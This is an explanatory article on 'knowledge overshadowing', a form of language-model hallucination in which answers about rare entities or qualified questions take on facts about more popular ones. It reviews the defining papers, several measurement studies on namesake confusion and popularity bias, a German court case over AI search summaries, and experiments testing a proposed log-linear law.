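# Knowledge overshadowing: why language models answer questions about rare entities with facts about popular ones

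## What is knowledge overshadowing, and what does a blended answer look like?

Knowledge overshadowing is an error in which a large language model answers a question as if part of it were absent, giving the answer that fits a more frequent association. For example, a user who asks for a female researcher in some field may get the name of the field's best-known man. *Knowledge Overshadowing Causes Amalgamated Hallucination in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2024) coined the term. *The Law of Knowledge Overshadowing* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) gave it a second definition and a wider set of tests. *Pierce the Mists, Greet the Sky* (Huang, Yan and colleagues, 2025), by a separate team, describes it as one activated piece of knowledge masking another relevant piece.

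All three papers treat overshadowing as a special case of hallucination. *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (2026) defines hallucination as a confident incorrect response, which excludes admissions of ignorance, and reports that only 35% of recent papers on the subject define it that way. In overshadowing, the model gives a false answer assembled from facts that are true of different entities. This is a blended answer, which the papers call an "amalgamated hallucination". Zhang and colleagues observed the error even when the training text contained only true statements.

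### Cases from the founding papers

In a 2024 paper, Zhang and colleagues questioned OLMo-7B, an open model whose training text, Dolma, is public, so they could count how often combinations of words occur in it. When prompted with "Tell me some outstanding female AI scientists", the model named Fei-Fei Li, who fits, then Emine Saner, who is a journalist, and then Yann LeCun and Yoshua Bengio, who are men. By the researchers' count, Dolma mentions male AI scientists 431 times and female AI scientists not once. Asked for male nurses, the model named a soccer player and a woman; Dolma mentions female nurses 112,177 times and male nurses 5,124 times. Asked for famous homosexual marriages, it listed Barack and Michelle Obama alongside Ellen DeGeneres and Portia de Rossi.

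The count of zero for female AI scientists is awkward as evidence of overshadowing. If the phrase never occurs, there may be no rare association for the frequent one to suppress, and the model may list men because it has learned of few women in the field. An answer from GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model, is also awkward. It offered Bengio as a female AI scientist with the remark "While not female", so the word "female" plainly affected the output, even though the model chose a name as if the word were missing.

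The 2025 paper has the best-known examples. When Zhang and colleagues asked Qwen, a Chinese model, for a very famous African researcher in machine learning, it gave Bengio again. Their opening illustration is the question "A famous singer in North Korea is?", which a model answers with Kim Jong Un, the country's leader, when Hyon Song-wol would be right. They also asked DeepSeek-V3 who wrote *Scaling Laws vs Model Architectures* and got "Kaplan, Yi Tay". Tay is the lead author, but Jared Kaplan led a different and much more famous paper on scaling laws, so the answer blends one name from each paper. GPT-4o correctly gave a probability of zero that a dead cat comes out of Schrödinger's box alive, but answered 50% when a longer description of the apparatus surrounded the word "dead".

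These cases were hand-picked, so they show that the error happens but can't be used to estimate how often. Of these models, only OLMo has public training text. For the others, it is reasonable to presume that Bengio or Kaplan appears more often in the training text, but this isn't based on a count.

### Some background on language models

Given some text, a language model assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next. *The Homogenizing Effect of Large Language Models on Human Expression and Thought* (2025) notes that next-token prediction remains the main driver of a model's behaviour even after it is trained to follow instructions. The probability of a continuation y given the text x is written p(y|x). When someone asks a model a question, the question is x and the answer is a probable y.

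A fact can be split into an entity, a relation and an attribute. In "Hyon Song-wol is a singer", the entity is Hyon Song-wol, the relation is occupation and the attribute is singer. Most factual questions supply two of these and ask for the third. Two facts can compete as answers to a question when the parts it supplies are largely the same for both.

A model without a search tool can draw only on what its weights retain of its training text. Weights are the billions of numbers that training adjusts, and each new example changes many that other facts also depend on. The survey *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models* (2026) cites a finding by Kandpal and colleagues that a model's ability to answer a question depends on how many times the relevant fact appears in its training data.

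Current models are stacks of layers with two main components, attention and multilayer perceptrons (MLPs). Attention carries information between positions in the text, for instance from the word "singer" to the position where the name must appear. The MLP layers transform the information at each position, and many researchers think of them as an associative memory, which returns a value when given a key. A model can therefore go wrong because too little information from a distinguishing word reaches the answer's position, or because the information arrives but doesn't retrieve the right value. *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2026) reports an example of the first failure, in which training on new knowledge weakened attention to the key entities in a question and the models relied too much on the surrounding words.

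In superposition, a model represents more features or facts than it has dimensions. In two dimensions, only two directions can be at right angles to each other, so a third must overlap with at least one of them. In several thousand dimensions, a model can fit a great many directions that overlap only slightly.

That overlap causes crosstalk. When a key for one fact enters the memory, stored pairs with similar keys also respond slightly, and their contributions mix into the output. Crosstalk might cause blended answers, since two questions that differ by one word probably have similar keys, but the founding papers do not make that argument. Zhang and colleagues discuss compression and competition between representations, and they did not test superposition or crosstalk.

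### Two definitions

The 2024 definition compares two predictions of the same model. A prompt contains two conditions, A and B, and condition A overshadows condition B when

p(y|AB) ≈ p(y|A),

that is, when the model's prediction with B in the prompt is nearly the same as its prediction without it. Take the North Korean question, with "a famous … in North Korea" as A and "singer" as B. Suppose (the numbers are invented) that a model asked simply for a famous North Korean puts 70% on Kim Jong Un and 2% on Hyon Song-wol. If the addition of "singer" moves these to 68% and 3%, the word has done almost nothing and A has overshadowed B.

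Zhang and colleagues derive the blended answer from two true statements, AB → C and AD → E. In the example, A with "leader" leads to Kim and A with "singer" leads to Hyon. When both predictions shrink to p(y|A), the model gives one answer to both questions, and the false statement AD → C appears: the singer is Kim. (The paper prints the false statement as AD → E, which is one of its own true ones; the measure defined later in the paper shows that AD → C is meant. Its table of OLMo prompts also exchanges the roles of A and B.)

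The 2025 definition uses two sets of training statements, m with the dominant answer Yₐ and n with the rare answer Y_b, where m is larger than n. All the statements have some words in common, called the shared context, and each statement also has words of its own, called the distinguishing cue. Overshadowing occurs when a prompt combines the shared context with a cue from the Y_b statements and the model outputs Yₐ. In the example, the shared context is "A famous … in North Korea is", the cue is "singer", Yₐ is Kim Jong Un and Y_b is Hyon Song-wol.

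This version uses two quantities. The popularity ratio is P = m/n, so five statements of the dominant fact for each statement of the rare one give P = 5. The relative length L is the combined length of the shared context and the cue, divided by the length of the cue. Zhang and colleagues calculate L for the North Korean prompt, which has six shared words and a one-word cue, as (6 + 1)/1 = 7. In practice they measure length in tokens.

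The 2024 and 2025 definitions can disagree. Suppose that "singer" raises the probability of Hyon from 2% to 35% and lowers that of Kim from 70% to 45%. The prediction has changed too much to meet the 2024 definition, but the case counts under the 2025 wording because Kim is still the most probable answer. The reverse happens with "the physicist Albert Einstein was born in", where deleting "physicist" doesn't change the prediction and the answer is right both times. The 2024 formula therefore shows only that a condition went unused, which is an error only if the condition should have mattered. It can be checked with just the model, by deleting words from the prompt, while applying the 2025 definition also requires the correct answer and, for P, a count of the training statements.

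Such a count is easy in an artificial dataset but hard in real text, as the illustration shows. The training sentences that Zhang and colleagues list about Kim describe him as shaping North Korea's policies, being praised by the country and being born there. None has the form "A famous … in North Korea is". They share only the country's name with the question, so the example fits the formal definition only loosely, and it is unclear what P would be for it.

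### The relative hallucination rate

Both papers measure the error with the same fraction. The recall rate, RR, is how often the model gives the dominant answer to the dominant fact's own questions, where it is correct. The hallucination rate, HR, is how often the model gives that same answer to the rare questions, where it is false. The relative hallucination rate is

R = HR / RR.

If a model gives the dominant answer to 90% of the questions for which it is correct and to 45% of the rare ones, for which it is wrong, R is 0.45/0.90 = 0.5. R is 0 when the model never gives the dominant answer to the rare questions, and 1 when it gives that answer equally often to both kinds, so that the distinguishing cue has no effect on how often it appears.

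Dividing accounts for how well a model has learned the dominant answer, since it can only misapply an answer it has learned. Suppose a half-trained model gives the dominant answer to 40% of the questions where that answer is correct and to 20% of the rare questions. Its raw hallucination rate is less than half that of the model above, but R is 0.5 for both because they misapply the dominant answer equally often relative to how often they give it correctly. R is therefore useful for comparing small models with large ones, or early training with late.

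The division also discards information, as some more invented cases show.

| Model | Dominant answer to its own questions (RR) | Dominant answer to rare questions (HR) | Correct answer to rare questions | R |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| W | 90% | 45% | 55% | 0.5 |
| X | 90% | 45% | 0% | 0.5 |
| Y | 10% | 5% | 5% | 0.5 |
| Z | 90% | 0% | 0% | 0 |

Model W answers more than half of the rare questions correctly, while model X answers none correctly because it gives other wrong answers to the remaining ones. Model Y has learned almost nothing. Model Z replies "I don't know" to every rare question and gets the same score as a model that answers them all correctly. That score is appropriate under the definition in *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, since Z never hallucinates, but it doesn't show that Z knows the rare facts.

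A more serious gap for explaining why the error happens is that R does not distinguish a model that stored the rare fact but failed to recall it from one that never learned it. Either can fall back on the dominant answer and score close to 1. Telling them apart requires asking for the rare fact in another way. *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Hu, Tong and colleagues, 2026) does this with probe questions that test each relevant fact alone, and many of the errors it records come from models that answered the probes correctly.

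### Three errors under one name

Researchers have used the label, or explanations very close to it, for errors that differ in what goes wrong.

The simplest case is a dropped qualifier. Bengio is a good answer to the question about machine learning if "African" or "female" is dropped, and 50% is the textbook answer for a cat that was alive when it went into the box. Models can also drop a negation. Asked who was *not* a theoretical physicist known for the theory of relativity, OLMo answered Albert Einstein. Hu and colleagues describe a related error in everyday advice. Many models recommend walking to a car wash 50 metres away, because short distances usually go with walking and the need to bring the car gets lost. On 500 forced-choice questions of this type, DeepSeek's model made 182 mistakes, Claude 81, GPT 44 and Gemini 18. These errors involve no obscure entity, and the models surely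 encode the fact that a car wash requires a car.

Another kind of error takes an attribute from a similar entity, as when Kaplan's name is put on Tay's paper. The question identifies one paper by its title, and the answer names someone who wrote a similar one. The distinguishing cue is which paper was asked about, and deleting one adjective would not make the answer true. This kind of error can overlap with dropped qualifiers, though. In an example from Hu and colleagues, a model must choose whether Enrico Fermi or Einstein is the physicist who did not formulate special relativity. If it picks Einstein, it has confused two similar scientists by dropping the "not".

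In the third error, the model merges people who have the same name. Chiang and Lee (2024), in *Merging Facts, Crafting Fallacies*, asked Llama-2-13b-chat, an open model from Meta, for a biography of Dick Hanley. The model wrote that he was born in 1936 and died in 1970, but it was a swimmer who was born in 1936 and an American football figure who died in 1970. Wikipedia supports each statement for one of the two men, so FActScore, a standard measure that checks statements one at a time, rates the paragraph as 100% factual.

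Of the three, the Hanley biography looks most like a blend, but it is the weakest evidence about memory. Chiang and Lee had placed five retrieved Wikipedia passages in the prompt and told the model to use only those. The facts came from these passages, so the error need not involve interference between facts stored in the weights. The case also does not fit the 2025 definition well. A bare name does not indicate which Hanley the user wants, although titles such as "Dick Hanley (Swimmer)" in the retrieved passages would have allowed the model to keep the men apart. And the error does not require one man to be more popular than the other.

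The training experiments in the founding papers mostly test cases where a model drops a qualifier or other cue in the question. In 2024 Zhang and colleagues trained models on questions about the time of an event, its location, a person's gender, and pairs of questions with and without "not". The 2025 paper adds the order of events, comparisons of numbers such as 9.8 and 9.11, and proverbs with an unusual last word. None of these tasks involves an obscure person who could be confused with a famous one.

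The location task shows that the "dominant fact" in such data is a popular answer rather than a popular event. Zhang and colleagues give a sample of six invented facts at a popularity ratio of 5. Each opens with the question "Where was this event location?" and then describes an event. The answer is Dubai for five of them, including Leonardo Balada accepting a job offer and Sylvano Bussotti discovering jazz. The answer is Istanbul for the sixth, in which a company called Majorette moves its headquarters. When the model answers Dubai to the sixth, it has in effect ignored the event description and answered only the question. Majorette does not resemble Balada or Bussotti, and none of the five Dubai events is more frequent than the move.

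The artificial data have the same structure. In one sample from *Pierce the Mists, Greet the Sky*, a fictional Starfire Crystal Engine outputs "Pure Nova" in five states and "Quantum Flux" in a sixth, cold ignition. If a model answers "Pure Nova" for cold ignition, the five stored facts may have overridden the sixth. The model could just as well have learned that this engine's output is Pure Nova and failed to learn the exception.

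## How often do models mix up real entities that share a name or resemble each other?

Researchers have measured how often models confuse real people, places or companies, which invented facts such as those about the Starfire Crystal Engine can't show. Their tests cover written biographies, document search, short questions and entity linking, which means matching a name in a text to the right entry in a source such as Wikipedia. The rates differ widely between tasks. In most of these tests the system also searches for documents before it answers, so a mix-up doesn't necessarily come from facts stored in a model's weights.

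### Biographies that merge namesakes

Chiang and Lee, who reported the merged biography of Dick Hanley, built the AmbigBio dataset from 500 names picked at random from Wikipedia's disambiguation pages, which list articles about different entities with the same name. On average, 4.6 entities share each name. Five language models wrote a biography for each name from retrieved Wikipedia passages, as in Hanley's case.

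One generated biography of John Hemming describes a historian and explorer who was born in Vancouver in 1935, grew up in England, attended Clapham Grammar School and took a physics degree at Oxford. Chiang and Lee traced these facts to three different men, but a reader would assume they were all about the same person.

As with Hanley, FActScore gives the biography 100%, because each claim is true of some John Hemming. Chiang and Lee's score, D-FActScore, first groups the claims that a reader would take to be about the same person. For each group, it finds the Wikipedia article that fits best and counts only the claims that article supports. The Hemming biography scored 71% on this measure. A biography with seven claims, for example, five about the historian and one about each of the other men, would get the same D-FActScore (5/7 ≈ 71%) but a FActScore of 100% (7/7).

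A text that covers several namesakes but keeps them apart loses nothing. One paragraph gave separate accounts of Joseph F. Smith the Mormon leader and Joseph F. Smith the congressman, and it scored 87% on both measures. Plain inventions lower both scores equally. The amount of mixing is therefore the gap between them, which is the share of claims that are true of someone, but not of the person the reader has in mind. Three annotators scored 100 biographies from each of three models:

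| Model | FActScore | D-FActScore | Gap | Biographies a reader can tell apart | People the facts come from |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) | 98.3% | 92.1% | 6.2 | 2.2 | 2.3 |
| Tulu 13B | 91.9% | 83.2% | 8.7 | 1.3 | 1.7 |
| Llama-2 13B | 94.8% | 78.4% | 16.4 | 1.0 | 1.7 |

About one in six of Llama's claims was true only of somebody else. Llama nearly always wrote what looked like a single biography, while ChatGPT usually described each namesake separately. Llama scored higher than Tulu on FActScore but lower on D-FActScore. Chiang and Lee explain that Llama tended to copy whole sentences from the passages, which made its individual claims accurate, but Tulu was better at separating the people.

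When OpenAI models do the grouping and checking automatically, the score shows less mixing in the same texts, with a gap of 8.9 points for Llama instead of 16.4. Chiang and Lee scored all 500 names this way, so the gaps they got, from 1.5 points for ChatGPT to 8.6 for Llama, are probably too low.

Chiang and Lee expected models to favor the more popular namesake, and checked the cases where the passages covered several people but the model wrote about only one. The models chose the person with the most Wikipedia page views 45% to 55% of the time. Random choice would pick that person 50% of the time with two candidates and 33% with three, so popularity had at most a modest influence once the passages were in the prompt.

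### Popularity bias in document search

Popularity matters much more when a system has to find the right document itself. Chen, Gudipati and colleagues tested this in *Evaluating Entity Disambiguation and the Role of Popularity in Retrieval-Based NLP* (2021) with AmbER sets, groups of questions about entities that share a name. Each question contains enough information to identify the entity. For example, "What musical instrument does Abe Lincoln play?" is about a trombonist of that name, not the president. The researchers generated about 80,000 queries from Wikidata, a public database of facts, and used page views to identify the most popular entity in each set.

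They tested four retrievers, the programs that search for documents. TF-IDF counts the words that a question and a document have in common and gives more weight to unusual ones. DPR uses neural networks to turn questions and documents into vectors, which it then compares. BLINK and Bootleg use neural networks to identify the entity in the question and rank documents accordingly. For questions about people, the results were:

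| Retriever | Right document first: most popular namesake | Right document first: less popular namesakes | Namesake ranked above right document: most popular | Namesake ranked above right document: less popular |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TF-IDF | 28.2% | 7.3% | 27.9% | 76.1% |
| DPR | 19.6% | 7.9% | 2.6% | 27.0% |
| BLINK | 40.5% | 24.6% | 4.4% | 27.6% |
| Bootleg | 77.1% | 59.1% | 3.7% | 28.7% |

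The three neural retrievers ranked a namesake above the right person in more than a quarter of the questions about less popular people, but in fewer than 5% of those about the most popular person with the same name. Chen and colleagues ran the same comparison for fact checking and for filling in database entries, covering films, songs, companies and other things as well as people. In every case the confusion rate was two to ten times as high for the less popular entities. The difference in accuracy also grew with the difference in page views. The questions were clear enough that seven volunteers, choosing between three documents, picked the right one about 98% of the time or more.

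TF-IDF has the highest confusion rate in the table, although it only counts words and has learned no associations from training text. Chen and colleagues suggest that this is because popular entities have longer Wikipedia articles, which are likely to contain the words of a question more often. A preference for popular entities therefore does not by itself show that facts stored in the same weights interfere with each other, because a system without such weights can have the same preference.

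Most of the bias toward popular entities came from the search for documents. When Chen and colleagues gave a question-answering model the correct document for questions about things other than people, it scored 85.1 out of 100 on the popular entities and 81.8 on the less popular ones. With 20 documents chosen by DPR instead, the scores fell to 31.3 and 20.4. In AmbigBio, too, popularity made little difference to how models used passages they already had.

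### Names with a more familiar meaning

*To Know or Not To Know?* (Sedova, Litschko and colleagues, 2024) tested six models, from the small Gemma and Mistral to Llama-3-70B and GPT-4o, without giving them documents. It used 49 names that belong both to a company and to something else, such as Apple, Jaguar, Amazon and Boeing.

The researchers first asked each model about each meaning of a name separately ("Tell me about fruit Apple") and kept only names for which every model gave sensible answers. They then asked each model to group a list of names by what they had in common, and treated the grouping as the model's preferred reading of those names. In the main test, they asked for a property that fits only one meaning, such as Apple's founding year or Boeing's date of birth. They graded whether the model answered about the right entity, not whether the year or date was correct.

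On average, the models chose the right entity 85.4% of the time when the question called for the preferred reading and 74.5% of the time when it called for the other one. Adding the type of entity, as in "the founding year of company Apple", raised these figures to 99.0% and 85.1%. This removed nearly all the errors on preferred readings but only about two fifths of those on alternative readings.

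The errors that remain look much like overshadowing. The prompt includes a hint about which meaning is intended, and the model has already given sensible answers about the less familiar meaning, but it still answers with the more familiar one. When asked for the date of birth of "a person Boeing", for example, Mixtral replied that Boeing is a corporation, not a person. The models differed widely, though. With the hint, Llama-3-70B chose the alternative reading correctly every time, while Gemma did so 69.4% of the time.

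Some of these errors are not hallucinations. When asked about Amazon's gender without a hint, Mixtral replied that Amazon is a company and has no gender, which is true, and a user could clear up the misunderstanding at once. A more serious error is giving a company's founding date as a person's date of birth, which Sedova and colleagues list among the common errors.

They attribute the preferences to popularity and report a strong correlation with Wikipedia page views. Amazon's company page has more than 38 million views and Nike's has 18 million. No model gave the gender of the mythological Amazon or Nike without a hint. Boeing the company is about 1.5 times as popular as its founder, and no model gave the founder's birth date unless the question mentioned a person. For Tesla, Disney and Versace, where the person is more popular than the company, the models tended to answer about the person.

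Page views are only a rough substitute for a count of training examples, though, and the grouping task may not reliably show which reading a model prefers. All six models read the fruit names as fruits, but the list contained Fig, Mango, Kiwi and Papaya as well as Apple, which suggests fruit regardless of which meaning of "Apple" a model has seen more often.

Sedova and colleagues also asked the models to confirm their own answers. The most consistent model, Llama-3-70B, fully confirmed its answers for just over 80% of the names. GPT-3.5 denied that Walt Disney was born on 5 December 1901, then gave that date as his birthday. A model's denial is therefore weak evidence that it lacks a fact, which matters for any experiment that uses yes-or-no questions to test a model's knowledge.

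### Are rare entities mistaken for popular ones?

Pengpun, Khanuja and Neubig (2026) found in *Think Before You Link* that confusion between entities accounts for a smaller share of errors on rare entities than on popular ones. The share should be larger for rare entities if models fail on them mainly by confusing them with popular ones. Their entity-linking test uses texts in Hindi, Indonesian, Japanese, Tamil and Vietnamese, accompanied by pictures. The system must give the title of the English Wikipedia article that matches a marked name or phrase in the text. The best system, a Qwen model with 8 billion parameters that reasons and searches Wikipedia, was right 87.9% of the time.

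The system's error rate was 8.4% on common entities and 31.1% on rare ones. Disambiguation errors made up 16.3% of the errors on common entities and 9.0% of those on rare ones. In one disambiguation error, the system linked "Kinabalu" to the city of Kota Kinabalu instead of a parliamentary constituency called Kinabalu.

These shares are easy to misread, because a smaller share of many errors can still be more errors. Multiplying each share by the error rate gives the percentage of all mentions that went wrong in each way:

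| Kind of error | Common entities | Rare entities |
|---|---|---|
| Completely wrong | 4.1% | 17.4% |
| Wrong format of the name | 1.7% | 7.2% |
| Disambiguation | 1.4% | 2.8% |
| Concept too broad, too narrow or adjacent | 0.3% | 2.7% |
| Other | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| All errors | 8.4% | 31.1% |

Disambiguation errors are thus about twice as likely for rare entities as for common ones, but they account for only 1.4 of the 22.7 percentage points between the two error rates, or about 6% of the gap. Some concept errors are also confusions between similar things, as when the system answered "Islamic family law" instead of "Islamic culture". Counting every concept error as a confusion raises the share to 17%. Completely wrong answers account for well over half of the gap.

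The "completely wrong" category could include some cases where a popular entity replaced a rare one, but the categories don't record which of the two was better known. In one published example, the system instead replaced a well-known entity with an obscure one. It misread the single character that Japanese newspapers use for "the United States" as the surname Mi.

More often, the system seems to have lacked the right information. In 72% of its errors, the search never returned the correct article. In another 23.5%, the model considered the correct entity in its reasoning and then rejected it. Pengpun and colleagues take this as a sign that disambiguation is still unsolved.

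A version of the same model without search had to rely on its weights. Disambiguation accounted for 10.9% of its 1,106 errors, so confusion between entities was not the leading cause there either. Adding search improved accuracy by 3.8 points overall, but by 18.8 points on entities with articles in very few languages. The simplest explanation is that the model had learned little about these entities, but a retrieved passage would also help if it had stored something about them and could not recall it.

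Pengpun and colleagues also define "rare" in an unusual way. They call an entity rare if it falls in the bottom 5% on any of 15 measures, including page views, article length and the number of Wikidata statements. The sets of entities that any two measures pick out overlap by only 37% on average. India's 2016 withdrawal of banknotes, for example, has a widely read article but few Wikidata statements. The study therefore compares well-documented entities with poorly documented ones. A direct test of overshadowing would need to compare the popularity of each wrong answer with that of the right one.

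On this evidence, confusion with popular entities causes some errors on rare ones, but probably only a small share, at least in entity linking. It could well cause a larger share of errors on short questions, which give a model much less context than a passage and a picture do.

### Mix-ups in search summaries

Confusion between entities has already led to a court ruling. On 28 May 2026, a regional court in Munich ordered Google to stop making a series of false claims about two publishing companies in its AI Overviews, the summaries that appear above search results (LG München I, 2026). When someone searched for one publisher's name with the German word for "scam", which Google's autocomplete had suggested, Google displayed a summary claiming that the publisher was known for dubious business practices, lured customers into subscriptions and frequently changed its name. The summary also included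 advice on what users should do.

The publishers argued that the summary had attributed information about unrelated companies to them. The court found that none of the linked pages connected the publishers to those companies. The first source listed was a law firm's warning about another business and did not mention the publishers. Later versions of the summary included a warning not to confuse the publisher with a dubious company that appeared in similar contexts.

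Google replied that the summary had a basis in real customer reviews, which complained of undelivered subscriptions and unjustified payment reminders. Some of the accusations may therefore have come from pages that really were about the publishers. The court granted most of the injunction. In June, Connor (2026) reported in *German court holds Google liable for fake AI answers* that the ruling was not yet final and Google planned to appeal.

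The court said the summary was produced by evaluating and combining several websites. A search product can therefore merge two companies while summarising pages about both, just as the models in AmbigBio merged people whose Wikipedia passages appeared side by side in the prompt. This differs from recalling a wrong fact from the model's weights. The weights may still have contributed to the false connection, since no linked page contained it, but the judgment concerns who is liable for the claims and does not examine how the model produced them.

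False claims about a real person or company don't always come from a mix-up. Schebitz (2026), in *Google haftet für KI-Falschaussagen*, reports that a court in Aachen issued an injunction over false statements about a senior hospital doctor that appeared in AI Mode, Google's chatbot-like form of search. Such statements could come from another doctor's record, but a model could also have made them up.

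## Does an imbalance in the training data cause the error?

Controlled experiments show that an imbalance in the training data can cause the error. When researchers train a model on invented facts and add more statements with the dominant answer, the model gives that answer to the rare question more often, even though the correct answer was in its training data. These experiments involve no search results or namesakes, which could also explain the error in tests on real entities. It is much less clear whether the error follows the simple law proposed for it, and whether the relative frequency of two facts matters more in ordinary models than the scarcity of one of them.

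### Fine-tuning on invented facts

In 2024 Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned five models, training them further on a small new dataset. They made the dataset by turning false statements from the CounterFact collection, such as "Jan Peerce performed jazz music at festivals", into questions with answers. Since the facts are invented, a model has to learn them from the new data.

The four tasks cover event times, locations, gender and negation. In the time task, for example, one question is when Rickard Macleod conducted groundbreaking research in psychology, and the answer is 2028, a randomly chosen future year. The negation task includes a question about who is a renowned physicist and another about who is *not*, each with a different invented name as its answer.

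For each task, the researchers built training sets with 10, 25, 50 or 100 dominant statements for every rare one. They ran through each set 40 times, repeated the whole procedure five times, and then asked the models the questions they had trained on. These are the relative hallucination rates for Llama-2-7B, along with its rates on a fifth dataset made of random tokens:

| Task | 10:1 | 25:1 | 50:1 | 100:1 |
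|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time of an event | 45.7% | 50.4% | 58.8% | 70.5% |
| Location of an event | 51.2% | 59.4% | 67.8% | 74.4% |
| Gender | 57.8% | 60.3% | 63.2% | 68.2% |
| Negation | 72.7% | 76.8% | 81.5% | 83.0% |
| Random tokens | 78.5% | 86.2% | 96.3% | 100.0% |

At 100:1, Llama gave the dominant year for rare events 70.5% as often as for events where that year was correct. On event times and locations, the rate rose at every step for Llama and the other four models (Mistral-7B, GPT-J-6B, Phi-2 and Pythia-410M). Pythia-410M, the smallest model, had the lowest rates, which rose from 16.5% to 26.3% on event times.

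Because the researchers set the ratio themselves, this is evidence of causation, not just correlation. But the lowest ratio they tried was 10:1, and without a balanced training set for comparison, we can't tell how much of Llama's 45.7% comes from the imbalance.

The negation task suggests that much of the error might remain even if the training data were balanced. Llama ignored the word "not" more often at a 10:1 ratio (72.7%) than it ignored the event description at 100:1 (70.5%), so the type of question mattered at least as much as a tenfold change in the ratio. Zhang and colleagues note that language models are prone to overlook negation, and the five models probably had this tendency before fine-tuning.

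### The log-linear law

For the 2025 paper, Zhang and colleagues trained models from scratch on sentences made of tokens drawn at random from a model's vocabulary. This removes both earlier knowledge and meaning. They used popularity ratios of 2, 5, 10, 25, 50 and 100 to 1 and held the relative length L at 5, then varied L while holding the ratio at 5. They report that the error rate follows

R(P) = α log(P/P_c) and R(L) = β log(L/L_c),

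with a third equation of the same form for the number of parameters in the model. The constants α, β, P_c and L_c come from fitting the equations to the measured rates.

Under this law, every tenfold increase in P adds the same number of percentage points to the rate, because a logarithm turns multiplication into addition. P_c is the ratio at which the predicted rate is zero. Suppose α is 25 points per tenfold increase and P_c is 1. The law then predicts a rate of 25% at 10:1, 50% at 100:1 and 75% at 1,000:1.

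The question about the famous singer in North Korea, which has L = 7, also illustrates the effect of length. If it asked for a "pop ballad singer", the six shared words would stay but the cue would have three words, so L would fall to (6 + 3)/3 = 3. If β were 30 points per tenfold increase in L, the longer cue would lower the error rate by 30 × log₁₀(7/3), or about 11 points. Adding 63 shared words to the original question would raise L to 70 and the error rate by 30 points.

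The 2024 study found the same tendency when the shared context was up to 100 times as long as the cue. In the 2025 paper, Zhang and colleagues argue that a short cue carries little semantic information, so a richer context outweighs it. This can't explain the result for sentences made of random tokens, which have no meaning. The cause may be how the models were trained. They learned to predict every token in the sentence, so in a long sentence the answer accounts for only a small part of the error that each training step corrects.

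Zhang and colleagues also use length to explain GPT-4o's wrong answer about the dead cat in Schrödinger's box. But the longer prompt contained more of the famous thought experiment, in which the cat starts out alive. Both the length and the content of the shared context changed, so this example is weaker evidence than the results with random tokens.

### Do the published rates fit the law?

If the law held exactly, the rise per tenfold increase in P would be the same in every interval. The 2024 rates allow a check. From 10:1 to 25:1, Llama's rate on event times rose by 4.7 points. That step is 0.398 of a tenfold increase (log₁₀ 2.5), so the rise per tenfold increase is 4.7/0.398 = 11.8 points. The same calculation for all five models gives:

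| Model | 10:1 to 25:1 | 25:1 to 50:1 | 50:1 to 100:1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 11.8 | 27.9 | 38.9 |
| Mistral-7B | 16.1 | 40.5 | 14.0 |
| GPT-J-6B | 13.1 | 17.9 | 37.5 |
| Phi-2 | 36.2 | 17.6 | 24.3 |
| Pythia-410M | 7.3 | 7.3 | 15.6 |

The slope changes in every row. Llama's rate climbs more than three times as steeply in the last interval as in the first, and GPT-J's climbs nearly three times as steeply. On random tokens, the curve can flatten instead. Pythia-1B's rate jumped from 38.9% to 80.3% in the first interval, then levelled off at 99.5% because it could not exceed 100%.

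A straight line is still a fair summary of Llama's four rates. The best-fitting line rises by 24.6 points per tenfold increase in the ratio and misses each rate by two or three points. But it is unreliable outside the tested ratios. It predicts an error rate of about 19% for perfectly balanced data, which nobody tested, and an impossible rate of over 100% for ratios above about 2,000:1. Ratios that large must be common in web text, where one fact may appear in ten documents and another in 100,000.

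The bend in Llama's curve is larger than the variation between its five training runs, which was under one point, but it could still reflect the particular facts chosen. The 2025 natural-language datasets have only ten rare statements per task at each ratio, so one more wrong answer raises a run's hallucination rate by ten points. If the 2024 datasets were equally small, different facts might have produced a differently shaped curve.

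Zhang and colleagues' main evidence for the law is a test of its predictions. They fitted it to the models trained on random tokens, then used it to predict the error rates of models fine-tuned on natural language. The predictions had an average relative error of 8.0%, which is 4 percentage points if the actual rate is 50%.

This average pools predictions about ratio, length and model size across the fine-tuning tasks, which in this paper also include logic, arithmetic and altered proverbs. The errors for ratio and length were somewhat larger than those for model size. A low average error also doesn't show that the relationship is a straight line, since the line fitted to Llama's bent curve above has an average relative error of just 4.3%.

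The predictions carried over from random tokens to natural language, which is surprising because the 2024 error rates differ so much between the two. At 10:1, Llama's rate was 78.5% on random tokens and 45.7% on event times. A prediction of the event-time rate from the random-token rate would have been off by 72% at this ratio and by 42% at 100:1. The 2025 experiments used other data, so these numbers don't refute the 8.0% figure. But the same model at the same ratio can have very different error rates on different types of data, so the law's constants need to be measured again when the type of data changes.

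### The ratio or the rarity?

A model may get a rare fact wrong because a competing fact is far more frequent, or because it has seen the rare fact too few times to learn it. The popularity ratio alone can't distinguish these causes, because multiplying the dominant statements by ten and removing nine tenths of the rare ones both raise it from 10 to 100.

The 2025 experiments separate the effect of imbalance from the effect of rarity, because each set contains exactly one rare statement alongside 2, 5, 10, 25, 50 or 100 dominant ones. The model trains on the rare statement once in every pass through the data, whatever the ratio, so the rise in errors can't come from training on it less often. This is the best evidence that imbalance itself causes errors. However, the dominant statements in a set describe different events that share an answer, rather than repeating a single fact.

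As the ratio rises, the rare statement makes up a smaller share of its set, falling from a third at 2:1 to less than a hundredth at 100:1. More updates from other statements therefore come between its appearances, and each update can undo some of what the model learned from the rare statement. The damage may happen during training rather than when the model recalls the answer.

Zhang and colleagues also left the law's dependence on the rare count untested, because they held that count at one and varied only the number of dominant statements, m. Their results would look the same if the error depended on m alone. If only the ratio matters, 100 dominant statements against ten rare ones should produce the same error rate as ten against one.

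Their theoretical argument has the same gap. It uses a generalisation bound, an upper limit on how badly a model will do on new examples of the kind it trained on. For the dominant statements the bound is, roughly,

error on new examples ≤ error in training + 2μC + √(log(1/δ)/2m),

where C measures how flexible the model is, μ gets smaller as L grows, and δ is the accepted probability that the bound fails. More dominant statements and a longer shared context both lower the limit. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the model generalises the dominant answer better, and they see overshadowing as the other side of this: the answer spreads to questions where it is wrong.

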